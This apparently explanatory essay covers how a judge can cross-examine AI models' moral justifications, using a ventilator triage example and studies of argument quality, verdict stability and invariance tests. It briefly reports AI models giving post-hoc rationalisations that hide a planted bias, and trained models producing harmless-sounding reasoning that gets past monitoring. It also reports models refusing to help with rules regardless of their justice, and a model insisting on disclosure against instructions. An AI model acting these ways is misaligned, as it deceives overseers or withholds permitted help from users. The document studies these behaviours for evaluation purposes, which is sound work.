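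Irrelevant premises can never give sufficient grounds for a conclusion, but premises that are acceptable and relevant can still be insufficient. This second failure is the easiest to miss, because every sentence in the answer is fine on its own. "Sufficient" can't mean "conclusive" here. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) quotes a passage in which Walton writes that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion, but should not accept it uncritically.

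### Nine models under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, combined Walton's questions and Govier's standards into a test for AI models. They took 200 dilemmas from the high-ambiguity part of an existing collection, MoralChoice, and removed the two actions it offers for each, so that the models had to find their own answers. The test had four phases:

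1. The model gave a verdict and a justification for it. The researchers also collected the reasoning it had produced before the verdict, where they could get it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, identified the main type of argument in the reasoning and in the justification separately. It chose from 13 types, with about 45 more as a fallback, and reworded the critical questions to fit the dilemma.
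3. The model answered the questions about each text.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the answers on Govier's standards, first one by one and then as a whole.

A cell was one grader's marks for one model's defence of one text on one dilemma. The full design had 7,200 cells. The researchers lost 400 because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and 22 to refusals and technical errors, leaving 6,778. A cell counted as a failure if the grader gave the lowest mark on any standard, for a single answer or for the defence as a whole.

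| Model | Cells with a failure | Dilemmas where reasoning and justification used different types of argument | Reasoning available to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not measured | None (encrypted) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 21.0% | Reasoning text |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 21.5% | Reasoning text |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% | Reasoning text |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 20.5% | Provider's summary |
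| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 23.0% | Reasoning text |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 33.5% | Steps written out on request |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 42.0% | Steps written out on request |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 37.5% | Provider's summary |

Overall, 18.2 percent of cells failed, and two models accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Almost none failed on relevance, and few failed on acceptability, meaning whether an answer was reasonable to believe. Most failed because the answers gave too little support for the model's position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly fell short when the graders looked at its defence as a whole (51.1 percent of its cells), and Llama 3.3 more often within single answers (46.9 percent).

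Length does not explain this, since defences with weak grounds had a median of 738 words and those with strong grounds 767. The weak ones hedged more, with 13.4 words like "might", "may" and "perhaps" per thousand, against 8.8 in the other defences. An expression of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27 percent of the weak ones, against 19 percent of the others. Models usually kept the claim but weakened it, and contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 percent of cells.

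The grades don't show that hedging is bad, because the graders could see the cautious wording and may have marked it down for its own sake. Henselmans and colleagues also acknowledge that their marking scheme records when a model narrows a claim, but not whether the narrowing is justified. For a judge, a hedge is a reason to go back to the record. If the model says that an equal chance "could arguably matter less" than the extra years, the judge can ask whether it still stands by row 8.

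### Models grading models

Both graders were also among the nine models under examination, but the results don't look like favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed its own defences more than half the time, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficiency at essentially the same rate. The two graders disagreed about failure on only 0.5 percent of the cells for GPT-5.4's defences.

A more serious problem is that the two graders might make the same mistakes. They agreed on whether a cell had failed in 89.6 percent of cases, but two graders who each failed 18 percent of cells at random would agree in about 70 percent. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, where most of the failures were, they disagreed on roughly three cells in ten. Humans settled all 352 disagreements, but the study reports no human check of the cells on which the graders agreed, so a mistake that both made would have gone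 uncorrected. Zhu and Lazar also caution that ambiguous wording and thin coverage in this field's marking schemes can produce score differences unrelated to how well a model reasons.

Llama 3.3's poor result is also partly an artefact. It often didn't use the required answer format, so the software treated its entire first reply as reasoning.

The most important finding for a judge is that every model the researchers could compare used different types of argument in its reasoning and its justification on at least 20 percent of dilemmas. The weakest part of this evidence is the labelling. One model assigned all the labels, and the study reports no test of whether it would give the same text the same label twice. If it did so only 80 percent of the time, a 20 percent mismatch would appear even if no model ever changed its argument. Some error of this kind is likely, because even people find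 the types hard to tell apart.

But random errors wouldn't push the labels in one direction, and the labels did shift toward arguments from consequences, which made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and 16 percent of the justifications. The most common type, which argues from a goal and the values behind it, fell from about 72 to 67 percent. So the change is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It also doesn't depend on the summaries used in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, since the mismatch was 21 to 23 percent for Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, whose reasoning the researchers could read.

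All eight models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their more polished justifications, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model defended its reasoning, the researchers pasted the reasoning back into the conversation, so the model had two texts to draw on instead of one. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out as the explanation, and it seems unwise to conclude much from such a small gap.

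### Reasons before and after the verdict

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) had earlier approached the same issue by comparing the reasons models gave before deciding with those they gave after. It used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half consequentialist (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and half deontological (about duties, rights or fairness).

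About 53 percent of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62 percent when they decided first. The first figure, an average across all models, is close to an even split, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning before the verdict as favouring deontological principles. Dilemmas about age drew the highest share of consequentialist reasons in both conditions, about 68 percent before the verdict and 79 percent after it.

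These figures come from separate runs, so they don't show a single model reasoning one way and then explaining itself another. The order also changed the decisions. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, so some of the difference in reasons may reflect different choices. Henselmans and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two texts from the same run, and they also found more talk of consequences after the verdict. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement on the direction of the shift makes it more credible than either study could alone.

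The reasons that models gave before deciding also predicted their decisions better than reasons given afterwards. In Samway and colleagues' data, models that gave certain reasons more often also tended to save the larger group more often, and these correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came first. This fits the idea that reasons stated afterwards are partly for show, but a correlation across models doesn't establish that the earlier reasons caused the decisions.

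Other research casts doubt even on the earlier reasoning. Among the work that Henselmans and colleagues review, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biases in prompts and found that models could rationalise the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that written reasoning became a less faithful guide to the answer as models became more capable. After Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on narrow malicious behaviour, the models sometimes planned deception openly and sometimes produced harmless-sounding rationalisations that got past monitoring. Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that the summaries providers show in place of the reasoning can misrepresent it. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with scoring criteria by philosophers, also notes that the "thinking" users see from closed models tends to be a generated summary.

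Haas and colleagues (2026) worry that a model might only imitate moral reasoning, producing suitable verdicts from a process that has nothing to do with morally relevant considerations. In the strong version of this worry, the imitation fails as soon as someone challenges a step. Some models did answer the critical questions put to them, and Henselmans and colleagues take this as evidence against the strong version. That seems right, but a system that can write a plausible argument for a verdict can presumably also write a plausible defence of that argument, whatever produced the verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by the same three researchers, reports that models fail tests of coherence when they have to act on their moral verdicts.

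### What a judge can conclude from the justification alone

Most people who consult a chatbot see only its justification and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. That is enough to test the argument, because a judge can check whether a premise is true without knowing whether it influenced the chatbot. The judge can also find contradictions between the justification and the chatbot's later answers.

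A good justification is weaker evidence for its conclusion than it seems. To check its scoring criteria, *MOREBENCH* had experts write high-quality reasoning for 30 dilemmas and had other experts argue just as carefully for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. So even when an AI argues very well for favoring the younger patient, there may be an equally good argument for drawing lots, and the judge should ask to see it before deciding.

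The judge also can't infer that the model cares about outcomes in general, or that it reached its verdict by multiplying 0.6 by 45. Counting years is the kind of reason one would expect in a dilemma about age, especially when the reason is given after the decision. In the ventilator argument, the reasons come before the verdict, but if the model did some hidden reasoning first, it may have settled on the verdict before writing the argument.

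A judge who wants better evidence about this can open several fresh sessions, give only the facts of the case in each, and ask the model to work through the considerations before it names a patient. If the model argues from fair innings to choose the younger patient in most sessions, the verdict has held up, but row 6 looks doubtful as a description of how the model decides. The hospital should then hesitate to assume that the model would choose the patient with more years to gain if both were 35.

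## Asking for verdicts on test cases

A *test case* is a real or invented situation that differs from the one the model has already argued. The model's verdict on it shows what else the principle behind its argument would require. The judge works out what the principle implies and gets the model to confirm the principle before describing the case.

To find an implication, the judge lists the facts the principle uses and the facts it ignores. Row 6 of the record uses two: whether the patients' chances are within five percentage points of each other, and how many years each would gain. It ignores how old the patients are, how many there are, and whether one of them is already on the ventilator. Any ignored fact can supply a test case. The judge keeps everyone's chance at 60 percent, sets the ignored fact against the years, and does the sum:

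- A 60-year-old could expect 20 more years, and a 30-year-old with a serious illness could expect 15. The expected gains are 0.6 × 20 = 12 years and 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the ventilator goes to the 60-year-old.
- One patient needs the ventilator for two weeks and could expect 50 more years. Two others need it for a week each, one after the other, and could expect 20 years each. The expected gains are 0.6 × 50 = 30 years and 2 × 0.6 × 20 = 24, so the one patient gets the ventilator and the other two die.

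Before mentioning either case, the judge reads rows 6 and 8 back and asks whether they hold for every choice between patients in this hospital. The model's reply is yes. If the judge described the cases first, the model could quietly build an exception for the two patients into its principle. (The model's replies in this section are invented, like the earlier ones.)

The second case also brings out a conflict in the record. In row 4 the model allowed that the number of lives might matter if one choice saved more, and in row 8 it accepted that nothing outweighs the extra years. These answers are compatible when the choice is between one patient and another, but when it is between two patients and one, the model has to give up one of them.

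The judge then describes the case and asks the model who should get the ventilator. The judge leaves out the sum because the model could use it to work out which answer is consistent.

### Accepting, distinguishing or revising

Kevin Ashley, who works on artificial intelligence and law at the University of Pittsburgh, modelled a similar exchange in US Supreme Court oral arguments. A lawyer proposes a test for deciding the case, and a justice describes a hypothetical situation where the test seems to give the wrong result. The lawyer can then defend the test, modify it or abandon it. One of Ashley's examples is *California v. Carney* (1985), in which police had searched a motor home without a warrant. If the lawyer proposes that police may search any vehicle that could drive away without a warrant, a justice might ask about a motor home in a trailer park, connected to water and electricity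 but still on its wheels. The lawyer can say that police may search that one too, or limit the test to vehicles that nobody is plainly using as a home.

An AI has similar options when the judge brings up the ill 30-year-old. It can accept the result and give the ventilator to the 60-year-old. It can distinguish the case by showing that the principle, as worded, doesn't cover it. If the illness also cut the 30-year-old's chance of survival to 50 percent, for instance, row 6 wouldn't apply. Or it can revise the principle, perhaps by giving priority to anyone who hasn't reached 40. In Ashley's model, the lawyer distinguishes a hypothetical by adding a condition to the test, so distinguishing and revising go together. It helps to keep them apart in the record, so that a distinction based on the existing wording leaves row 6 unchanged, while one that needs a new condition counts as a revision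 and gets a new row.

A model that accepts the result its principle implies has been consistent, and the judge must then decide whether they accept it too. If they don't, that counts against the principle, though not by much if the judge is unsure of their own verdict on such an unfamiliar case. The judge should insist on an answer that names one patient, because "The principle would tend to favour the 60-year-old" doesn't commit the model to a verdict.

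Revisions need closer checking, since a model that may add any exception it likes can rescue any principle. An exception is *ad hoc* if the only thing in its favour is that it avoids the awkward result. Suppose that, in the case of two patients against one, the model revises row 6 so that years decide only between equal numbers of patients. When asked why, it says that losing two patients would be very hard on the staff. The judge can test that reason by asking whether a patient whom the nurses adore should get the ventilator ahead of one they barely know. If the model says no, it doesn't accept its own reason, and the exception is ad hoc.

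Suppose the model says instead that every patient has an equal claim to be saved, so two claims beat one. That reason would make sense to someone who had never heard of the awkward case, so the exception is principled. But the reason also applies to the original case, where one patient's claim faces another's, and there it suggests drawing lots. The model has fixed row 6 with a reason that undermines row 8. Ad hoc exceptions rarely create conflicts like this elsewhere in the argument, which is one way to recognise them.

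The judge can also return to a point in the conversation before the test case, open several branches, and ask the model in each one what exceptions the principle has. If the model mentions the number of patients unprompted in most branches, it probably didn't invent that exception to fit the test case.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

The simplest test uses two cases that differ in only one feature. The best-known pair comes from the philosopher James Rachels (1975), who argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him drown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels invites us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that if typical killings are worse than typical cases of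 letting die, other factors must explain the difference.

A ventilator version would use two cases. In the first, the two patients arrive together. In the second, the 65-year-old is already on the ventilator when the 35-year-old arrives. Under row 6, the younger patient gets the ventilator in both cases, which in the second means taking it away from someone who will die without it. If the model's verdict is to leave the older patient on the ventilator, something besides years is affecting its verdicts, and row 6 is incomplete.

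If the verdict stays the same, the feature that was changed may still matter in other cases. Rachels concluded from one pair of cases that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and in 1988 Shelly Kagan called this step the additive fallacy. It assumes that each feature adds its own separate amount to how good or bad an act is, whatever the other features are. On that assumption, a feature that makes no difference in one pair contributes zero, so it can't make a difference in another pair either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kagan's reply that someone could describe a different pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. The same reasoning would prove that killing is both worse and not worse. Kagan also asked why the features should add up rather than, say, multiply.

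The model multiplies years by the chance of survival, so if neither patient has any chance, 0 × 45 equals 0 × 18 and the years make no difference. A judge who tried only that pair would wrongly conclude that years never matter. A judge could make the same mistake with age. On John Harris's view, with its threshold of 70, it makes no difference whether a patient is 40 or 60, but it does make a difference whether a patient is 60 or 75. Frances Kamm defends a general principle, the Principle of Contextual Interaction, on which a feature's effect can depend on the other features present.

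One reply is that the feature was badly described. Years of life count for nothing without some chance of living them, but *expected* years may count equally in every case, so addition works once the right quantities are added. People do seem to weigh considerations by something like addition, feeling that some count for an option and others against it. But a judge seldom knows beforehand which quantities are the right ones.

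A more modest reply is enough for cross-examination, because the judge only needs to test the model's general claim, not prove that a feature never matters. A single pair of cases can refute that claim. If row 6 is supposed to settle the matter, but the verdict changes between two cases with the same years and chances, row 6 doesn't settle it. If the verdict stays the same, the judge should test the same feature in two or three other settings before drawing any conclusion.

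Changing a detail of a test case should change the verdict only if the detail is morally relevant. In an example UAB Reporter gives from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine as part of a surprise party, and no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want test questions with a range of such replaceable details, some relevant and some not.

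### Scales, reversed roles and one bad option

A scaled series changes one quantity step by step. The original patients differ by 27 years of remaining life, and the judge can reduce that gap to 10 years, then 5, then 1, then a few weeks. The model has said it would withdraw row 6 if a few weeks could decide who lives, so at some point it ought to stop choosing by remaining years and perhaps switch to a lottery. It doesn't need to name an exact threshold in advance. But if it chooses by remaining years when the gap is 10 years, draws lots at 5 and chooses by remaining years again at 1, no single threshold could explain its answers.

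In the reversed-roles design, the judge repeats an earlier case with the two people's places swapped. The earlier case had a 65-year-old on the ventilator and a 35-year-old arriving later, so now the 35-year-old is on the ventilator and the 65-year-old arrives later. Under row 6, the younger patient gets the ventilator both times. A model that leaves the ventilator with whoever already has it will choose the older patient in the first case and the younger in the second. The judge needs both cases to see this pattern, because the second answer alone would seem to support row 6.

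The last design gives the model one clearly worse option. Suppose the 35-year-old has refused ventilation in writing, after careful thought, and the 65-year-old wants it. The families and doctors all agree that the older patient should get it. Hardly any moral view would still support giving it to the 35-year-old, so a judge can be about as sure of the right answer here as in any moral case. The test works best when the clearly better option goes against the model's earlier verdict, as it does here, because a model that merely repeats "the younger patient" will fail.

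### Nine models in three simulated jobs

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans turned several of these designs into measurements in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They argue that an AI system can't follow any set of values, whichever set someone chooses, unless it has a coherent *policy*, meaning a pattern of verdicts that responds to what matters and to nothing else. They propose four conditions for this:

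| Condition | What it requires | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording a scenario doesn't change how often the model acts. | 1 if all wordings give the same rate; 0 if they split as evenly as possible between "always" and "never" |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the verdict rate moves in one direction or stays put. | Net change divided by total movement, after a correction for chance |
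| Decisiveness | The model chooses the same way nearly every time. | 1 if it always or never acts; 0 if it acts half the time |
| Pareto viability | The model avoids an option if everyone affected prefers another and the rules allow that other one. | 1 if it always picks the better option; 0 if it does no better than chance |

Suppose a model acts in 10, 40, 20, 60 and 90 percent of runs as the stakes rise. The net change is 80 points and the total movement is 30 + 20 + 40 + 30 = 120 points, so the model's monotonicity score is 80/120, or about 0.67, before the correction. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the scores on the four conditions, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

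The experiment put nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site with a developing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer wants it to intervene at once. In another, it works in technical support and must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down over cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the model can answer or just link to the privacy policy.

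The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also wrote two versions of each combination that settled the dilemma, one in each direction. In the leak scenario, for example, a manager gives permission to intervene, or the need to intervene at once disappears. They ran each of these 50 settled versions 20 times, for a total of 10,500 runs per model across all scenarios.

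No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios, and average scores across the scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. At the same level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another with the same morally relevant facts. Eight of the nine models had at least one such gap of more than 50 points.

The models did better on the scaled series. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2 percent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth.

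Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem with the settled versions of the data question. It almost always disclosed the details, which is a defensible general rule, but it sometimes insisted on disclosing them even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online.

Success in one scenario didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 and 0.35. This is the most useful finding for a hospital, because a model that answers questions about ventilators well may still answer questions about hospital beds badly.

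A low decisiveness score can reflect sensitivity to wording, which already lowers the stability score. On the data question, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, and Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time. But they calculate the score from the average over all five wordings. A model that always acted on three wordings and never on the other two would average 60 percent and score 0.04, even though its verdict on each prompt never changed.

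The condition also penalises random choice, which is sometimes a reasonable policy. If a model gave the ventilator to each patient in half the runs, it would score zero, although a person who chose by tossing a coin might be acting fairly. A model that recommended a coin toss in every run, however, would count as decisive.

The paper suggests from these results that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", alignment being the effort to make AI systems follow human values or intentions. Three scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim. One failure shows that a model isn't coherent everywhere, but it may still be coherent in other cases, and four models scored 0.98 or more on the leak. All three scenarios are also dilemmas with two defensible options, where one would expect wording to have the most influence, and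 many decisions are easier than that. The 99-point gap is also the largest of 15 for that model, which has one gap for each level of stakes in each scenario.

Libert and colleagues acknowledge that three scenarios are a small sample and that a scripted history leading to a single choice isn't realistic. They argue, though, that a model whose verdicts are unstable in a controlled setting won't give stable ones in a messier one. This is plausible, but a real workplace might supply the extra fact that settles the matter. It is therefore safer for a judge to test a model on several decisions of the kind it will face.

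### Why famous cases test little

The researchers wrote new scenarios because models may recognise old ones. In an earlier experiment, described in the paper's appendix, they used a published scenario that tempts an AI trading agent into insider trading, and varied its names, formatting and wording. Three of the seven models never broke the rules in 27,000 trials. Those three may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to refuse this well-known scenario. Every variant kept the structure of the original, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

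When a case is famous, a model can easily imitate moral reasoning instead of doing it, a worry that Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. A judge who asks about Smith and Jones may well get Rachels's conclusion followed by Kagan's objection, both of which are in any decent anthology or encyclopedia.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, found some evidence of this. They gave models the premises of standard philosophical arguments and asked for the conclusion, with and without the passage each argument came from. Removing the passage barely lowered scores and often raised them. In one condition, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679, where 1 is a perfect match. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already know these arguments. They may, but a good reasoner could also have worked out the conclusion from the premises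 alone. The results are also preliminary, because the arguments came from only three encyclopedia articles and the grading software's scores agreed only moderately with a human's.

To stop models from guessing what the questioner wants to hear, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that the models haven't seen before. According to UAB Reporter, one of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. That is literally impossible, so presumably a man donates sperm to his son, which makes the child the genetic half-brother of the man who raises it. A model that goes by surface resemblance might bring up incest, but no relatives have had sex, and the child's genetic parents needn't be related. The relevant considerations include what the child should be told and whether the family put pressure on the donor.

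Few judges will think of anything so ingenious, but they can reverse a familiar expectation. In triage cases, the younger patient usually has more years left to live, so the ill 30-year-old and the healthier 60-year-old make a better test than the original pair.

### Facts buried in detail

Even a new case can show the model much of what is morally relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues note that people who write such cases keep only the details that matter, use words like "steal" and "save" that signal what is at stake, and end with a question that demands a choice. Readers also assume that any detail a writer mentions is important.

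To see how much this helps, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with 12 cases each. Six models and some non-experts had to identify the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Hundreds of other people compared the answers in pairs. The models did well in the first experiment, which used published cases. The second used unpublished stories with no loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model were significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying the relevant features.

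The effect was smaller than "significantly worse" may suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, and its estimate implies that people would still prefer its answer to the human one about 41 percent of the time. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers for each case with each model's first answer, which favored the humans in both experiments. Professional philosophers did no better than the other humans. The two experiments used entirely different stories, so irrelevant detail may not be the whole explanation.

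Lazar, who co-wrote the paper, gave a more favourable assessment in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026). He calls the set of 12 cases too small and describes a follow-up with 1,000. The researchers asked models to list the relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding distractions such as irrelevant facts or a surrounding chat. The lists stayed largely the same. Based partly on this result and partly on his work with Zhu on checklists, Lazar thinks that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for today's best models.

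The follow-up is much larger and should carry more weight than the earlier result on the narrow question of distraction. But it compares a model's second list with its first, so it wouldn't detect a feature the model overlooked both times. Lazar also allows that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, although one very small model did struggle with it. And he still thinks that in any case under 500 words, somebody has already done most of the sorting.

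His group found a clearer weakness when it asked models to help people get round rules. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd and others deserved obedience, so the verdict should have changed with the facts, but for several models it hardly did. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate either way, while xAI's Grok helped with both kinds. Claude and Gemini models distinguished between them somewhat better.

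A judge can easily hide a relevant fact among irrelevant ones. Instead of a summary, the judge can give the model two pages of ward notes that mention a broken lift, a visiting nephew, a change of antibiotics and, somewhere in the middle, an illness that leaves the younger patient only 15 years to live. If the model still argues as if that patient had 45 years left, it missed the one fact that its own principle depends on.

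### Predicting the next verdict

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations test whether a model's verdicts match those of people. The hospital instead wants to know whether anyone can predict the model's verdicts from the principle it gives.

To test whether the model follows its stated principle, the judge can write perhaps 20 new cases and use only the principle to predict the model's verdict on each. The judge then puts each case to the model in a fresh session that doesn't mention the principle. If the principle were still in the conversation, the model could apply it just because it was there, and its verdicts would show little about how it normally judges such cases.

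The choice of cases matters more than their number, because different principles often agree. Here are three rules a model might in fact be following, with the verdicts they give when everyone's chance of survival is equal:

| Case | Most years saved | Most lives, then most years | Youngest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 35-year-old with 45 years left, or a 65-year-old with 18 | The 35-year-old | The 35-year-old | The 35-year-old |
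| A 30-year-old with 15 years left, or a 60-year-old with 20 | The 60-year-old | The 60-year-old | The 30-year-old |
| A 30-year-old with 50 years left, or two 62-year-olds with 20 each | The 30-year-old | The two 62-year-olds | The 30-year-old |

The original case can't distinguish between these rules, but the other two cases together can. A judge who filled the list with cases like the first could get every prediction right without learning which rule explains the verdicts. For the same reason, the judge should compare the stated principle with a cruder rule. If row 6 predicts 18 verdicts out of 20 and "youngest first" predicts 17, the result is only weak evidence for row 6 over the cruder rule.

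Early results were poor. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two psychological questionnaires, one on how much general values matter and one on judgments of specific acts. The models answered each questionnaire about as consistently as people do, but their general values accounted for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their specific judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Both models are now several generations old, and people's stated values don't predict their judgments very well either.

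Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar carried out a newer test, which Lazar describes. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that differ only in the amount of something valuable. (A ladder might start with saving one child and end with saving a thousand.) The models agreed with the intended order about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per comparison. A model that values the seventh rung more than the first should also choose it more often over anything else. The best models got 70 to 80 percent on this test, and a model without the usual training to act as an assistant got 10. (Lazar's post defines the score as the share of violations, but it treats higher scores as better, so the figures must refer to the share of cases without one.)

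So even when a model accepts a simple ranking almost perfectly, predictions based on that ranking can fail fairly often. Some of the failures could be due to chance. If a model's true rates for two neighbouring rungs were 50 and 55 percent, 20 trials of each would put them in the wrong order roughly a third of the time. The statements were also fairly arbitrary, and choosing between them isn't the same as deciding who gets treatment.

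Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on subjects close to those in their alignment training. The ladders fit this idea, but his group hasn't yet tested it properly. If he's right, predictions that succeed on textbook triage will be least reliable for the unusual cases that a hospital is most likely to want help with. Some of the 20 cases should therefore be unusual, such as a patient whose ventilator is on loan from another hospital that now wants it back.

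## Asking the same question in different forms

A test case changes a fact that might matter to the verdict. An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter, such as which patient the question mentions first, and the judge checks whether the verdict stays the same. This doesn't require an opinion about who should get the ventilator, only an opinion about what has no bearing on it. The procedure has five steps:

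1. Choose one feature and write down why it shouldn't affect the answer.
2. Write a second version of the question that differs only in that feature, and read the two side by side for accidental changes.
3. Fix the form of the reply. "End by naming one patient, or write 'draw lots'" gives the judge something to count.
4. Put each version to the model several times, in a fresh session each time, alternating between the two.
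5. Count the verdicts, including refusals and non-answers, and compare.

Each session contains only the facts of the case. Alternating between the original question and the changed version guards against changes on the provider's side. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the same question about a moral dilemma to OpenAI's GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent, although the prompt and the model version were identical. One possible cause is a change to OpenAI's safety filters. A judge who ran the original question one week and the changed version the next could mistake a drop like that for an effect of the wording.

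Six kinds of change are worth trying:

| Change | Two versions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Who should get the ventilator?" / "Which patient should the hospital put on the ventilator?" | A near-synonym brings in a new idea. "Who deserves it?" asks about merit. |
| Yes/no direction | "Should the 35-year-old get it?" / "Should the 65-year-old get it?" | Here the answers should be opposite, but a model that favours a lottery can say no to both. |
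| Order of considerations | The extra years first, then the equal chance / the reverse | A "but" between the two gives the second more weight. |
| One message or several | Both considerations at once / one, then a reply, then the other | The second version also makes the model answer after hearing only one side. |
| Point of view | "I have to decide" / "A doctor has to decide" | If "I" could be one of the patients, the case has changed. |
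| The user's declared opinion | "I lean towards the younger patient" / "I lean towards the older patient" | From a doctor who has examined both patients, the opinion may be evidence. |

The last row means a single remark at the start, not an argument with the model.

### Telling an effect from chance

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose it picks the younger patient in 90 percent of runs. Two runs will then disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if a judge asks each version of a question once and gets different verdicts, this variation alone may explain the difference.

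Repeating the question in each order helps a judge tell whether the order affects the verdict. Suppose the model picks the younger patient in nine of ten runs when that patient comes first in the question, and in three of ten when the older patient comes first. If the order made no difference, the probability that these twelve verdicts for the younger patient would split at least this unevenly is about 2 percent, by *Fisher's exact test*. The order therefore probably does matter.

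With fewer runs, the judge can detect only larger differences. With three runs of each version, chance alone would produce a complete reversal (three against none, in either direction) up to 10 percent of the time. With five runs of each, a split of five against one barely meets the usual 5 percent threshold. With ten, nine against three meets it, but nine against four doesn't. Twenty runs of each can detect a fall from 18 to 11, and a hundred can detect a fall from 90 to 78.

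Someone typing into a chat window might manage 40 runs in about an hour, enough for ten of the original question and ten each of three changed versions. With so few runs, the judge can reliably detect only very large effects. If a change cut the younger patient's share from 90 to 30 percent, a comparison of ten runs of each version would fail to detect it about a third of the time, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the change had no effect. The judge should therefore concentrate on the two or three changes most likely to occur in practice. For a hospital, these are probably the order of the patients and the doctor's own opinion. A hospital that can automate its questions can do hundreds of runs.

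Testing more changes raises the risk of a false alarm. A judge who tests six and accepts any result with a p-value below 5 percent has up to a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The judge should do a second batch of runs before believing a surprising result.

If the ten runs of the original question split six to four, the model has no firm verdict, and there isn't much point in asking what might change it.

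### Order, splitting and the user's opinion

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports invariance tests across 48,000 simulated conversations, more than any judge could conduct. The tests used 200 short dilemmas from *MOREBENCH*, half about everyday life and half about risky choices that an AI agent might face. Each came with one consideration for an action and one against it. In one, someone with a small budget is buying supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops.

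A scripted user described the dilemma, gave both considerations and finally asked, "So what do I do?" The researchers varied four things:

- the order of the two considerations
- whether they came in one message or two
- whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or gave no opinion
- whether the user added a further remark, which could be relevant or irrelevant, and in ordinary type or capitals

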